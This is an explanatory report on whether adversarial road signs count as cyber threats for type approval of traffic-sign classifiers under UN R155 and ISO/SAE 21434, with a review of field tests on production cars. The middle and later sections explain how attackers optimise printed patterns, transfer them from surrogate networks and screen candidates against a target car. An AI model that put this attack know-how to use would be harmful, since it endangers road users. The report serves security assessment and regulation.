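# Type approval of learned traffic-sign classifiers under UN Regulation No. 155 and ISO/SAE 21434

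## What gets approved, and what a traffic-sign classifier does

Traffic-sign recognition (TSR) is a driver-assistance function that finds road signs in a camera image and shows them to the driver or passes them to the car's speed control. A trained neural network, the traffic-sign classifier, usually identifies each sign. Researchers have shown that printed patterns can make such networks miss a sign or report one that is not there. UN Regulation No. 155 (R155), in force since January 2021, makes cyber security a condition of type approval, an authority's decision that a vehicle type meets a regulation. Manufacturers need this approval before they may sell vehicles of that type. Most manufacturers use the engineering standard ISO/SAE 21434 to meet R155.

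A classifier cannot get R155 approval, whether or not it has this weakness, because R155 has no approval for components.

The text in force, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), provides for two documents. (Governments negotiate these rules under the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, or UNECE.) The first is a certificate for the manufacturer's cyber security management system (CSMS), the organisational processes by which the company finds, treats and monitors cyber risk. The second is the approval of a vehicle type. The model certificate has space for the manufacturer's name and address but not for a vehicle. The approval form has spaces for make, type, vehicle category and plant. A classifier can appear only in the file supporting that form, where the manufacturer describes the systems relevant to cyber security and their components.

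The definition of "vehicle type" is fairly loose. Two cars belong to different types if they differ in the manufacturer's designation, or in essential aspects of their electronic architecture and external interfaces that affect cyber security. Cars that run different versions of a classifier on the same camera unit, with the same connections, would probably belong to one type, though the manufacturer may have to notify the authority of the change.

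### The two steps

The vehicle manufacturer, or its accredited representative, first applies for a CSMS certificate, submitting documents that describe the system and a signed declaration that the necessary processes exist. The approval authority, or its technical service (the testing organisation that works for it), checks that those processes cover development, production and the years after production until every vehicle of the type has reached the end of its life. The certificate is valid for up to three years.

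Once it has the certificate, the manufacturer applies for approval of a particular vehicle type. It submits a second file containing the outcome of the risk assessment, the mitigations, the tests and their results, and a description of the supply chain. The authority or technical service checks the documents and then tests a sample of the documented measures on a vehicle. The authority may approve the type only if it satisfies the regulation, which also lists grounds on which the authority must refuse.

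Manufacturers of cars, goods vehicles and trailers first approved before 1 July 2024 did not have to develop them under the CSMS if they could show that this had not been possible and that they had adequately considered cyber security during development. Some cars now on the road therefore have classifiers that were not developed under a certified process.

Italy's national procedure shows how the work is divided in practice. The Italian Ministry of Infrastructure and Sustainable Mobility's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2022) assigns the CSMS assessment to the approval authority, which appoints a commission to audit the manufacturer on site. A technical service within the ministry assesses the vehicle type, and its manager decides the outcome before the authority issues the approval. The CSMS assessment may take at most 21 days and the vehicle type assessment at most 17. Either team may consist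 of two people if they hold the right qualifications between them. If the technical service finds that the CSMS needs changing, it suspends the vehicle approval.

The two decisions need not come from the same country. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155 and R156* (2026), an entry in a tracker of UN regulatory papers, summarises a May 2026 proposal to make authorities refuse approval if a different authority issued the CSMS certificate, so that one authority assesses both the management system and the vehicle. Associations of vehicle makers and suppliers objected that manufacturers would end up with several approvals of one management system. The UN working group discussed the proposal in September 2026 without reaching consensus, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the minutes. The concern behind the proposal has some merit for a classifier, because the authority that approves the car may never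 have audited the maker's process for dealing with newly published attacks.

R155 applies to vehicles of categories L (motorcycles and other light vehicles), M (passenger vehicles), N (goods vehicles) and O (trailers) that have at least one electronic control unit, so it covers any car with TSR. In the EU, the general safety regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), makes R155 mandatory. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, by the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, lists the EU dates for passenger and goods vehicles as 6 July 2022 for new types and 7 July 2024 for types that already had an approval. The dates for small-series cars and vans were two years later. Motorcycles and similar vehicles must comply from 11 December 2027, according to IGARR's regulatory news item *EU* (2025).

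R155 has no component approval, but the United Kingdom has proposed adding it. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* summarises the proposal as it stood in August 2026. It would cover only parts that draw power or read data through existing approved interfaces, for installation on vehicles that already hold R155 approval. An add-on camera that only displays the speed limit might qualify, but a factory-fitted camera that feeds the speed control would not. CLEPA, the European suppliers' association, opposes separate approval for parts needed for the initial vehicle approval, arguing that their security depends on how they interact with the rest of the vehicle (GlobalAutoRegs, *Component/STU type approval under UN R155*). The working group was still discussing the British proposal in the autumn of 2026.

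### What ISO/SAE 21434 is, and what the supplier owes

ISO/SAE 21434 is a voluntary standard that contains vocabulary, requirements and guidelines for cyber security engineering. A company can use it to build a CSMS. A committee of the International Organization for Standardization and one of SAE, the engineers' association, jointly wrote the first edition (ISO/SAE, 2021) to replace an earlier SAE guidebook.

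R155 requires approval authorities to have staff with cyber security skills and knowledge of automotive risk assessment. A footnote to that requirement lists ISO/SAE 21434 as one of three examples of relevant literature. The regulation does not require manufacturers to follow the standard, and following it does not automatically entitle them to approval.

In practice, ISO/SAE 21434 carries more weight than the footnote suggests. The UN forum that adopts vehicle regulations keeps an interpretation document for R155, and GlobalAutoRegs records that the forum updated it in 2022 to match the published standard. The Italian procedure follows that document closely. It does not require manufacturers to have a certificate of conformity with ISO/SAE 21434, but for almost every CSMS requirement it lists clauses of the standard that can serve as evidence, such as clauses 9 to 11 for development and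 clause 12 for production. For the vehicle type, it cites clause 15, on threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), which rates each attack by its impact and feasibility. The cyber security experts on Italian assessment teams need at least 40 hours of training in total on R155 and the standard. A manufacturer could use other evidence, but its assessors would be less familiar with it.

ISO/SAE 21434 does not set a pass/fail threshold for a product. *Cyber Security Approval Criteria* (2024), a paper on the application of R155, attributes the lack of uniform product-level assessment criteria to the standard's risk-based approach. Two competent teams could follow the standard and accept different levels of risk in the same camera.

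The supplier of the camera or classifier does not apply for R155 approval. The Vehicle Certification Agency notes that only vehicle manufacturers can obtain it, and that they must identify which suppliers bring risk into the vehicle and pass security requirements down to them. Clause 7 of ISO/SAE 21434 covers the agreements that divide this work. Under the Italian criteria, the supplier requirement is unmet if the relevant contracts contain no cyber security requirements.

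R155 has no checklist of what a supplier hands over. It works backwards from what the authority needs: the vehicle maker's information and the supplier's, taken together, must let the assessor judge the risk assessment, the mitigations and the tests. For a classifier, that would reasonably include:

- what the network takes in and puts out, and what the rest of the car does with the result
- the supplier's own analysis of how someone could attack it
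- the protective measures and an explanation of how they work
- the tests, who ran them, the pass criteria and the results.

Even when information is a supplier's proprietary know-how, the manufacturer or supplier must provide enough of it for proper checks, and the authority must keep it confidential. R155 does not mention trained weights or training images, and the assessor decides whether "enough" includes them.

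The Italian Ministry of Infrastructure and Sustainable Mobility accepts that legally binding requirements are hard to impose beyond the second tier of suppliers. If the camera maker is the first tier and a software firm that trains the network is the second, then whoever supplied that firm with labelled images or a ready-made base network is in the third tier and hard to bind by contract.

### From camera to speed control

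The classifier is one stage in a pipeline. A camera behind the windscreen captures a stream of images, and a processor corrects their exposure and colour. Signs are small in these images. On a camera that spreads 1,920 pixels over a 50-degree view, a sign 60 centimetres wide is about 22 pixels across at 60 metres.

A detector then searches each image for regions that look like signs and draws a box around each one. If it misses a sign, no later stage will process that sign. The classifier receives the contents of a box, rescaled to a fixed size, and computes a score for every sign type it was trained to recognise. It outputs the type with the highest score, usually only if that score exceeds a threshold. Some manufacturers combine the detector and classifier in a single network, but detection and classification remain distinct tasks that can be defeated in different ways.

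Much of the research concerns the classifier alone. *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks* (Hamon and Junklewitz, 2023), a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, used a fairly basic network trained on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public collection of sign images. Those images are already cropped to the sign, so no detector is needed to find it.

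In a car, the classifier's output goes to a memory that links sightings of the same sign across successive images and typically reports a sign only after several sightings agree. The memory also holds a speed limit after the sign has passed out of view, until another sign or some other rule cancels it. An attack that causes a misreading for a fraction of a second may therefore have no effect, but a misreading that gets reported can stay in force for a long stretch of road.

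Many systems then compare the result with the speed limit stored in map data, which does not include limits for recent roadworks. Manufacturers differ in which source they trust when the camera and map disagree. Finally, the system either shows a symbol on the dashboard, where an attentive driver may notice an error, or sends a value to the speed limiter or cruise control, where the car may act on an error before anyone notices. R155 requires the risk assessment to cover the elements of the vehicle and their interactions, so the assessment must trace a misreading by the classifier through to its effect on the display or the car's speed.

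### Adversarial examples, transfer and robustness bounds

Write *f* for the classifier, *x* for an image of a sign and *c* for the correct sign type. An adversarial example is an altered image *x + d* for which

*f(x + d) ≠ c*

although a person would still see the original sign. The attacker may be content with any wrong answer, or may aim for a particular one, such as a higher speed limit.

In the simplest laboratory version, *d* can change every pixel a little, which requires access to the image inside the car. An attacker who can only alter the sign physically has no such access, so Hamon and Junklewitz describe the physical attack with a mask *M*, a grid the size of the image that has a 1 wherever the attacker can change the surface and a 0 everywhere else. Multiplying *d* by *M*, pixel by pixel, leaves only the changes that fall on the sticker or poster. Within that area, the attacker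 can make the colours as strong as they like.

To find *d*, the attacker defines a function that measures how far the network is from the wrong answer and reduces it step by step, using the network's gradients (the rates at which its output changes as each pixel changes). A printed pattern also has to work from different distances and angles and in different light. GRAPHITE, the attack that Hamon and Junklewitz examined, handles this by optimising over 100 transformed versions of the image at once. It starts with a mask that typically covers the whole image, finds a pattern that succeeds on at least 80 per cent of the versions, removes the regions that contribute least and repeats until the attack fails. The attacker then prints the last pattern that worked.

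Following the gradients requires access to the network, and an outsider rarely has access to the one in a production car. In a black-box transfer attack, the attacker instead designs the pattern on a surrogate, a network they can inspect, and then uses it against the car's network. Hamon and Junklewitz consider it likely that adversarial patches transfer between models.

Geometry helps to explain why. Suppose the attacker moves the image a small distance *e* in the direction that raises the surrogate's error fastest. The error of the network in the car then changes by roughly *e × g × cos(a)*, where *g* is the steepness of that network's error and *a* is the angle between the two networks' steepest directions. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and in that many dimensions two unrelated directions are almost always close to a right angle, which would make the product nearly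 zero. The two networks' directions partly line up, however, because the networks learned the same task from similar pictures and tend to depend on similar cues, such as the colour of the rim or the curve of a digit. Partial alignment can be enough if the pattern is strong. The calculation holds only for small changes, and a sticker is a large one, so it explains why transfer is possible but doesn't predict how often it will succeed on a given car.

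A robustness bound is a proof that a classifier *f* gives the same output for an image *x* after any change *d* in a stated set, so *f(x + d) = f(x)*. The proof covers only that set, so a bound for faint changes across the whole image gives no assurance against a bold sticker in one corner.

Hamon and Junklewitz consider the underlying vulnerability proven for every known kind of machine-learning model, including deep networks, and existing mitigations only partly effective. Suppose a manufacturer with a valid CSMS certificate applies for approval of a new vehicle type. The manufacturer knows that the classifier in the vehicle's TSR system is vulnerable to adversarial signs, and it has no robustness bound for the patterns an attacker could print. May an authority approve the vehicle type?

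## Whether an altered road sign counts as a cyber threat

An adversarial sign is a real sign, sticker or poster that someone has altered so that the classifier misreads it while a person notices little or nothing wrong. It carries no code and connects to nothing, and the attacker never needs to touch the car. If it is not a cyber threat, R155 does not oblige the manufacturer to assess it, and the authority could approve the vehicle without considering the classifier's vulnerability to it.

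### The definitions

Under R155, a vehicle has cyber security when it and its functions are protected against "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components" (paragraph 2.2). A threat is "a potential cause of an unwanted incident" that may harm a system, an organisation or an individual (2.12). A vulnerability is a weakness of an asset or mitigation that one or more threats can exploit (2.13). A risk is the potential that a threat will exploit a vehicle's vulnerabilities and so harm the organisation or an individual (2.9).

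The definitions of threat, vulnerability and risk easily cover an adversarial sign. A poster that makes a car's classifier read 30 as 80 is a threat because it is a potential cause of an unwanted incident, and paragraph 2.12 does not require the cause to be digital or even deliberate. The classifier's tendency to misread such posters is the vulnerability, and the risk is that a poster exploits it and the speeding car hits someone.

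Paragraph 2.2 is harder. R155 does not define "cyber threat", and "threat" alone would cover even black ice, so "cyber" must narrow it somehow. The threat must also be "to electrical or electronic components". The camera and its processor are electronic components, but the poster does not change either. On a strict view, a threat to a component has to damage it, alter it or take control of it, while on a looser view it is enough that someone can feed the component an input that makes it produce a wrong result. Annex 5 gives some idea of which view the drafters took, because it lists threats that every manufacturer must consider.

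### The nearest entries in Annex 5

Part A of Annex 5 lists vulnerabilities and attack methods in a table that UNECE describes as a baseline. Each entry is an example within a broader group. No entry mentions road signs or machine learning, but five cover closely related threats.

| Entry | Example | Group |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | Spoofing of messages by impersonation, such as radio messages between vehicles or satellite positioning messages | Communication channels |
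| 6.1 | Accepting information from an unreliable or untrusted source | Communication channels |
| 16.3 | Interference with short range wireless systems or sensors | External connectivity and connections |
| 27.1 | Hardware or software that someone built to enable an attack, or that fails its design criteria for stopping one | Weaknesses open to exploitation: compromised parts or supplies |
| 32.1 | Tampering with or replacing electronic hardware; manipulating the information a sensor collects, for example with a magnet | Weaknesses open to exploitation: physical manipulation of systems |

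A false speed-limit sign resembles the forged message in entry 4.1, since it passes for a notice from the highway authority and the entry's heading covers "messages or data received by the vehicle". The entry fits an appearing attack, which makes the system report a sign that is not there, but it fits a hiding attack poorly, because an attacker who makes the system miss a real sign has not impersonated anyone. The group also concerns communication channels, where a message has a sender and a format that the car can check, and a road sign has no sender or format of that kind. Even for the signals that entry 4.1 names, it was unclear what check was required. In 2022 SAE asked the UN working party to clarify what Annex 5 requires for authenticating satellite positioning messages, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

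The heading above entry 6.1 limits it to messages that arrive over communication channels. Without that limit, the entry would also cover what a camera sees, since anyone can put something at the roadside. Every TSR system would then be accepting untrusted information all the time, because a car cannot authenticate even a genuine road sign.

Whether entry 16.3 covers cameras depends on whether "short range wireless" describes only "systems" or "sensors" as well. On the first reading, the entry covers interference with any sensor, including a camera. On the second, it covers devices such as wireless tyre-pressure sensors but not cameras. The group heading supports the second reading, as does the mitigation that Annex 5 pairs with the entry, security controls on systems with remote access. Even on the first reading, a sticker doesn't interfere with a camera in the usual sense, as a laser pointed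 at the lens would, because the camera still records the sticker accurately.

Entry 27.1 describes a weakness in the product, while the other four describe something an attacker does or a channel lets through. A classifier that failed a design criterion for resisting printed patterns would fit the wording, but only if the manufacturer had set such a criterion. A manufacturer that never set one would fall outside the entry, while a more careful competitor that set a target and missed it would come under it. The drafters can hardly have wanted that. The heading about compromised parts suggests that they had the supply chain in mind. A network in which someone at the training firm had planted a hidden trigger would fit very well, but that is a different attack from putting a poster beside the road.

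The closest parallel to an adversarial sign is the magnet in entry 32.1. The annex gives the example of a Hall effect sensor connected to the gearbox. The vehicle uses the sensor's response to magnetic fields to register movement inside the gearbox. A person holding a magnet to the sensor can make the vehicle register the wrong movement without opening the sensor, rewriting its software or sending it a message. The sensor still responds correctly to the field around it. Similarly, the camera correctly records an adversarial sign, but the classifier outputs the wrong speed limit.

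The entry comes under "physical manipulation of systems", and the person with the magnet needs access to the vehicle. An altered sign, however, may be 60 metres away and affects every susceptible car that passes. A manufacturer could fairly argue that a road sign is not one of the vehicle's systems, so altering it does not manipulate a system.

Still, the strict view of paragraph 2.2 cannot be right, because UNECE counts the magnet as a threat even though the component stays intact and works as designed. The same is true of a receiver that picks up a forged positioning signal. The mitigation for falsified driving data in Part B of the annex also mentions "data manipulation attacks on sensors". A threat "to" an electronic component can therefore be a false input.

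The list in Part A may grow, though the latest proposal does not concern signs. In April 2026 the United Kingdom proposed additions to cover risks from companies that operate automated vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs summarises the additions as spoofed and malicious messages, tampering with code and data, denial of service, viruses and unauthorised access.

### "Any other relevant risk"

A manufacturer must consider more than the threats listed in Annex 5. Paragraph 7.3.3 requires it to identify the critical elements of the vehicle type and perform an "exhaustive" risk assessment. The assessment must cover the vehicle's own elements, interactions with external systems, the risks related to all the threats in Part A of the annex, and "any other relevant risk".

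A road sign is probably not an external system, because R155 defines a system as a set of components that implements a function. The catch-all for other "relevant" risks is more useful. Paragraph 2.9 defines "risk" in terms of "threat", and an adversarial sign meets both definitions, neither of which contains the word "cyber". R155 does not define "relevant", but in a regulation on cyber security it must mean relevant to cyber security, so the catch-all does not cover worn tyres. Under the catch-all, a poster does not have to fit an entry written for radio messages.

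Annex 5 encourages manufacturers to look beyond its entries. Its introduction requires the threat analysis to consider the possible impacts of an attack, partly because these may help to "identify additional risks". The first impact it lists is an effect on the safe operation of the vehicle. A manufacturer that asked what could make a car speed up where it should not would fairly soon identify the traffic-sign classifier as a possible cause.

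This part of paragraph 7.3.3 requires the manufacturer to consider the risk. It doesn't determine how serious the risk is or what the manufacturer must do about it.

### The case for security and the case for safety

One argument for treating an adversarial sign as a security matter is that somebody designs it to make the car misbehave by exploiting a weakness they know of in its software. The attacker computes the pattern and uses paper only to deliver it. This is still an attack on software, just as it would be if someone carried a malicious file to the car on a USB stick. The camera is an interface between the software and the outside world, and the manufacturer can't close it.

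Intent also changes the engineering because an attacker, unlike snow or dirt, can design a pattern to exploit a particular network's weaknesses, repeat it wherever it will do most harm, and change it when the manufacturer responds. A test drive of a million kilometres might never pass an adversarial sign, but that would not show how hard it is to make one. Security engineers already assess what an attack would take and who could carry it out, and they monitor for new methods after the product is on sale, as R155 requires.

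Engineers who treat an altered sign as a safety problem can argue that nobody has gained access to the car, changed its code or forged a message. The camera, processor and software work as the manufacturer built them, but the classifier is not good enough at reading signs. Graffiti, a peeling surface, wet snow or a football club's sticker may expose the same weakness. The car cannot detect whether the person who applied a sticker meant harm, and the remedy (better perception, or less reliance on it) is much the same either way. The usual cyber security tools, such as encryption and access control, do not stop the classifier from misreading a sign.

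Another objection is that counting any deception of a camera as a cyber threat makes the category too broad. It would include a mannequin at the kerb that makes a car brake. People have always been able to steal a stop sign, turn it to face the wrong way or paint a false line on the road. Police treat this as vandalism or worse, but nobody used to call it a cyber-attack. On this view, the misreading is a limit of the function and belongs under ISO 21448, the standard written for such limits.

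### What ISO 21448 covers

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise from a function's limits when nothing has broken. It defines safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by "functional insufficiencies". These can be gaps in the specification, such as no rule for what the car should do at a sign half covered by snow, or limits in performance, such as a network that gets the sign wrong even though the specification is sound.

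The standard applies where safety depends on the vehicle being properly aware of its surroundings through complex sensors and processing. It is meant especially for emergency intervention systems and for driving automation from level 1, where the car first takes over part of the driving, to level 5, full automation. A sign reader that feeds the cruise control fits this description better than one that only lights a symbol on the dashboard. The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse.

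ISO 21448 otherwise suits a misreading classifier, but it excludes "cybersecurity threats" and deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use, which it calls feature abuse. The feature-abuse exclusion may not cover a person who puts up a poster, since that person is not using the system. An earlier edition, ISO (2019), more broadly excluded any "intentional alteration to the system operation", which arguably includes an adversarial sign. ISO has since withdrawn that edition, but the R155 footnote that lists ISO/SAE 21434 still names it, along with the functional safety standard ISO 26262. ISO has also registered a project for a second edition of the full standard, and its stated scope repeats the 2022 exclusions.

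The case for treating an adversarial sign as a safety issue is therefore circular. ISO 21448 covers the sign only if it is not a cyber security threat, which is the point in dispute.

The dispute has practical consequences because manufacturers often assign SOTIF and cybersecurity to different teams. Suppose the SOTIF team lists the conditions that could make the sign classifier fail, including low sun, fog, faded paint, snow and adversarial stickers. It then removes the stickers because the SOTIF standard excludes cybersecurity threats. The security team lists the ways into the vehicle: the mobile connection, Bluetooth, the diagnostic port and the internal network. It may never consider the camera lens. If it does, it finds no access to control and no message to authenticate, so it assumes the SOTIF team is handling the attack. Both teams have followed their procedures, but neither analysis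 includes the attack. An R155 assessor who reads only the security file would have to notice that it is missing.

Naming either team as the scenario's owner would prevent this. Both teams would still have work to do, because the SOTIF team knows how the classifier fails and the security team knows how to estimate what an attacker could do.

### What official and technical bodies say

UN guidance on R155 tends to support including the attack, but does not settle the dispute. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working party agreed in 2020 that the regulation "stands on its own", while endorsing the interpretation document for members new to cyber security. The document can therefore help an assessor interpret paragraph 7.3.3 but cannot add to it.

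Under the Italian ministry's criteria, which follow that document, a manufacturer's processes should consider "all probable sources of risk", including "dependencies external to the vehicle". The ministry does not give road signs as an example, but a TSR system depends on them. Any element that contributes to vehicle safety may count as critical, and the manufacturer should be able to justify its decision on whether an element is critical. The ministry suggests using vulnerability-sharing platforms and conferences to keep the risk assessment current. A manufacturer that followed machine-learning research conferences would have difficulty claiming that it did not know about adversarial signs.

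Under the same criteria, a manufacturer's risk assessment may rate a threat "not relevant" or its risk negligible. For the overlap between safety and security, the criteria cite PAS 11281, a British Standards Institution specification, but do not state which team should be responsible for a problem that involves both.

*Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, a 2021 report by Dede, Hamon and colleagues, treats altered road signs as a cyber security issue. ENISA (the EU's cyber security agency) and the EU's Joint Research Centre published it jointly. Its typical examples of attacks on a vehicle's AI are paint on the road that misguides navigation and stickers on a stop sign that prevent recognition. The report notes that such attacks may not require access to the vehicle's internal systems, and it urges manufacturers to build in defences even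 though the attacks are difficult to carry out.

The report uses two attacks on a TSR model to illustrate the problem. In one, a faint change to every pixel of an image containing two signs made the model detect more than 100 signs with high confidence. This attack requires access to the image inside the car, so everyone would count it as a cyber-attack. In the other, a sticker-like pattern on a "keep right" sign made the model classify the sign as "priority road". Whether this second kind counts as a cyber-attack is disputed, but the report presents both as attacks on the same system without distinguishing between them.

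The report has limited legal weight. It carries a notice that its scientific output does not imply a policy position of the European Commission, and Dede and colleagues mention R155 mainly as a possible aid to supply chain security. The report is also not independent of the Joint Research Centre's later study of printed attacks, since Hamon and Junklewitz worked on both. It does show that a public cyber security agency did not require an intrusion to call something a cyber security problem. Dede and colleagues also recommend putting automotive, machine learning and cyber security experts on the same team, which would help with the gap between the SOTIF and security analyses.

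In *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022), the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) describes the manipulation of sensor data as an emerging area of cyber security, in addition to traditional changes to software. It recommends that manufacturers consider the risks of false GPS signals, "road sign modification", jammed or deceived radar and lidar (laser ranging), blinded cameras and "excitation of machine learning false positives". An appearing attack would count as both road sign modification and excitation of false positives.

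The draft had "or" before the last item in that list. The National Motor Freight Traffic Association, a US trucking body, pointed out that manufacturers might then think they needed to consider only one of the items. NHTSA agreed and changed the word to "and", as it explains in the notice announcing the final version. The notice also describes the recommendation as part of risk assessment, for which the guidance refers to the TARA clause of ISO/SAE 21434.

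NHTSA's guidance is voluntary, and the United States neither approves vehicle types nor belongs to the UN agreement behind R155. When commenters asked for references to R155, NHTSA declined because type-approval standards were well beyond the purpose of its document. The guidance therefore can't show what R155 means. But it does treat altered road signs as a cyber security matter, and NHTSA, as a safety regulator, has no particular reason to broaden that field.

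### Which reading the text supports

R155 better supports treating an altered sign as a cyber threat, though mainly through the catch-all in paragraph 7.3.3. An adversarial sign meets the definitions of threat and risk, and the magnet example in entry 32.1 shows that a false input to an undamaged sensor can be a cyber threat. But none of the five entries clearly covers the sign, so a manufacturer relying on Annex 5 alone could reasonably argue for leaving it out.

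A workable definition of a "cyber" threat is one in which the attacker exploits a weakness in how the vehicle's electronics or software process an input. This excludes black ice and stolen stop signs, since a stolen sign deprives a human driver of the same information. A sticker that drivers ignore but that makes the network misread the sign would count, even if someone cut it out by hand without computing anything. Some cases will be borderline, such as a sign so badly defaced that some drivers misread it too.

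The classifier still falls under ISO 21448 (SOTIF) even if an altered sign is treated as a cyber threat. Snow, fading and harmless stickers remain SOTIF problems, and one improvement to the network may help with all of them. Only deliberate attacks have to appear in the R155 risk assessment.

An authority could still accept the argument that altered signs fall entirely under ISO 21448, since R155 does not mention road signs. The manufacturer would then have to explain how a standard that excludes cyber security threats covers an attacker who designs a pattern to defeat the manufacturer's software. Entering the attack in the TARA and defending a low rating there would be simpler, if the evidence from real cars supports that rating.

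## What adversarial signs have done to real cars

Most research on adversarial signs has used networks that the researchers trained or downloaded. At least four projects have tested altered signs or posters on production cars, and their reported success rates range from under 7 per cent to 97 per cent. An assessor who read only one of them could therefore be misled about how often the attack works.

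### The first stickers and the first car

The best-known early work is *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt et al., 2018). *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu et al., 2025) credits Eykholt's team as the first to investigate how robust traffic-sign classifiers are. The team printed computed patterns and put them on signs. When the results first circulated, Fortune (2017) reported that the team's network consistently read a stop sign with what looked like natural weathering as a 45 mph speed limit. Four rectangular stickers on a stop sign worked almost as reliably. However, the team attacked its own network, and according to Fortune the researchers said the attack would most likely not work unchanged on existing self-driving cars.

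The first reported success against a production car came from Harman International's automotive security unit. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) used a black-box transfer attack. They designed about 1,500 altered speed-limit signs using surrogate classifiers, displayed them on a television screen and photographed the screen from various positions. They then ran the photographs through a separate classifier that they had not used in the design. It misclassified about 100 of the signs in more than 90 per cent of the views, and the researchers chose by hand which of these to print at full size.

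Researchers put printed, altered signs among unaltered ones around a test track in the Negev desert and drove one car past them for several laps. About 40 per cent of the altered signs fooled the car's traffic-sign recognition (TSR) system, and those that worked did so on almost every lap.

The 40 per cent success rate covers only signs that had passed a screening step. Before adding that step, Morgulis and colleagues had expected fewer than 5 per cent of their signs to transfer. The rate also depends on what they counted as a success. Some signs unexpectedly made the TSR system freeze for about a minute, and these count as successes, so the share that produced a false speed limit was lower. Signs that the system ignored count as failures, because ignoring a suspicious sign is a reasonable response. But if the car ignores a genuine 30 km/h sign that someone has altered, the driver gets no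 warning of the limit, which is the aim of a hiding attack.

In a cruder test soon afterward, technicians at the security company McAfee stuck a strip of electrical tape across the middle of the "3" on a 35 mph sign, and a Tesla read the limit as 85 mph. The cruise control then accelerated the car, according to Claims Journal's *Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Into Speeding in a Test* (2020). The researcher at the wheel slowed the car safely, and McAfee said the problem was not a serious risk to motorists. Mobileye, which supplied the camera system, replied that autonomous vehicles would not rely on sensing alone and would also use sources such as crowd-sourced maps (Fortune, 2020).

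A "3" with a bar across it looks a little like an "8" to people too, so this is a borderline case of an adversarial sign. It is still useful evidence because the car's speed changed. In the other tests on production cars, the researchers recorded what the TSR system reported, not how the car responded.

### Thirty combinations on four cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest of the four projects, and their results are the least encouraging for an attacker. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, they tried three hiding attacks from the academic literature on four production cars, using patterns they had designed on two surrogate networks. They tested 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, car and sign type, three times each.

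Two of the 30 combinations succeeded in all three runs and the other 28 never succeeded, so the average success rate was 6.67 per cent. The papers that introduced the attacks had reported an average of 51.6 per cent.

Two patterns defeated one car's recognition of stop signs every time, and no attack succeeded in the other tests. The average of 6.67 per cent therefore describes none of the four cars. It is also of little use to an approval authority, which approves one vehicle type at a time and needs to know whether the car it is assessing resembles the one that failed.

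With only three runs per attack, no single one of the 28 failures proves much. An attack that works a third of the time would still fail all three runs in about 30 per cent of cases, since (2/3)³ is roughly 0.30. The failures are more informative together, because if all 28 attacks worked a third of the time, about 20 should have succeeded at least once, and none did.

The results were all or nothing, which suggests that success depends mainly on whether the pattern suits the car, and less on chance. The Negev test supports this, because the signs that worked there also kept working. This matters for rating the attack's feasibility. Someone who prints one pattern from a published paper and tries it on an unknown car will probably fail, but someone who can borrow a car of the same model and test a few dozen patterns may find one that works nearly every time.

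### How a car's memory changes the odds

Wang and colleagues also examined why attacks that did well on research models did so badly on cars. One likely reason is a design they call spatial memorization. Once the TSR system has detected a sign, it keeps that sign in memory until the car has passed it, even if it cannot recognise the sign in later images. Three of the four cars behaved this way. The design is sensible because a lorry or a wiper blade may block the camera's view at any moment, and it wasn't necessarily meant as a defence against attacks.

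Most academic papers report the share of video frames in which an attack works. With spatial memorization, that share can be badly misleading about the whole approach to a sign. Let *p* be the probability that the attack works at any one detection moment, meaning a point at which the system would otherwise register what it sees, and let *n* be the number of such moments as the car approaches. A hiding attack has to work at every one of them, because a single correct detection puts the real sign into memory. If the moments are independent, its overall chance of success is

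*pⁿ*

An appearing attack has to work only once, because a single false detection puts the false sign into memory. Its chance is

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

Wang and colleagues plot these formulas for two to five moments. The table extends the calculation to ten, for a hiding attack with a 90 per cent chance of working at each moment and an appearing attack with a 10 per cent chance.

| Detection moments | Hiding attack, 90% at each | Appearing attack, 10% at each |
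|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 2 | 81% | 19% |
| 5 | 59% | 41% |
| 10 | 35% | 65% |

Over ten moments, the hiding attack is less likely to succeed than the appearing attack, even though its success rate in the frame-by-frame test was nine times higher. To succeed in nine approaches out of ten, a hiding attack would have to work about 99 per cent of the time at each moment, while an appearing attack would need to work only about 21 per cent of the time.

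The calculation assumes that there are ten moments and that they are independent. But successive images of a sign look much alike, so a pattern that works at 30 metres will probably still work at 29. If all ten moments succeeded or failed together, the overall chances would stay at 90 and 10 per cent. Real cars should fall somewhere between those figures and the ones in the bottom row.

The result also depends heavily on the rule the system uses to register a sign. Many cars wait for several sightings to agree. If a car accepts a sign only after seeing it at three of ten moments, the appearing attack's chance of success falls from 65 per cent to about 7 per cent. The hiding attack's chance rises from 35 to about 93 per cent, because it can now allow up to two sightings instead of having to prevent every one, which is much easier. So the claim that inventing a sign is easier than hiding one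 holds for a car that remembers a sign after a single sighting, but may be wrong for a car with a strict confirmation rule. Outsiders usually cannot see the rule, so an assessor would have to ask the supplier for it before applying any published success rate to the vehicle.

### Posters that look like street art

An appearing attack called DiffSign produced the opposite result, 97 per cent. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a text-to-image model to make posters resembling logos or graffiti. They steered the model so that a sign detector would report a particular road sign in the picture, and removed features that people use to recognise that sign, such as the word on a stop sign. The attacker does not need to touch a real sign and could put the poster on a billboard or the back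 of a van, where a highway authority inspecting its signs would not look for it.

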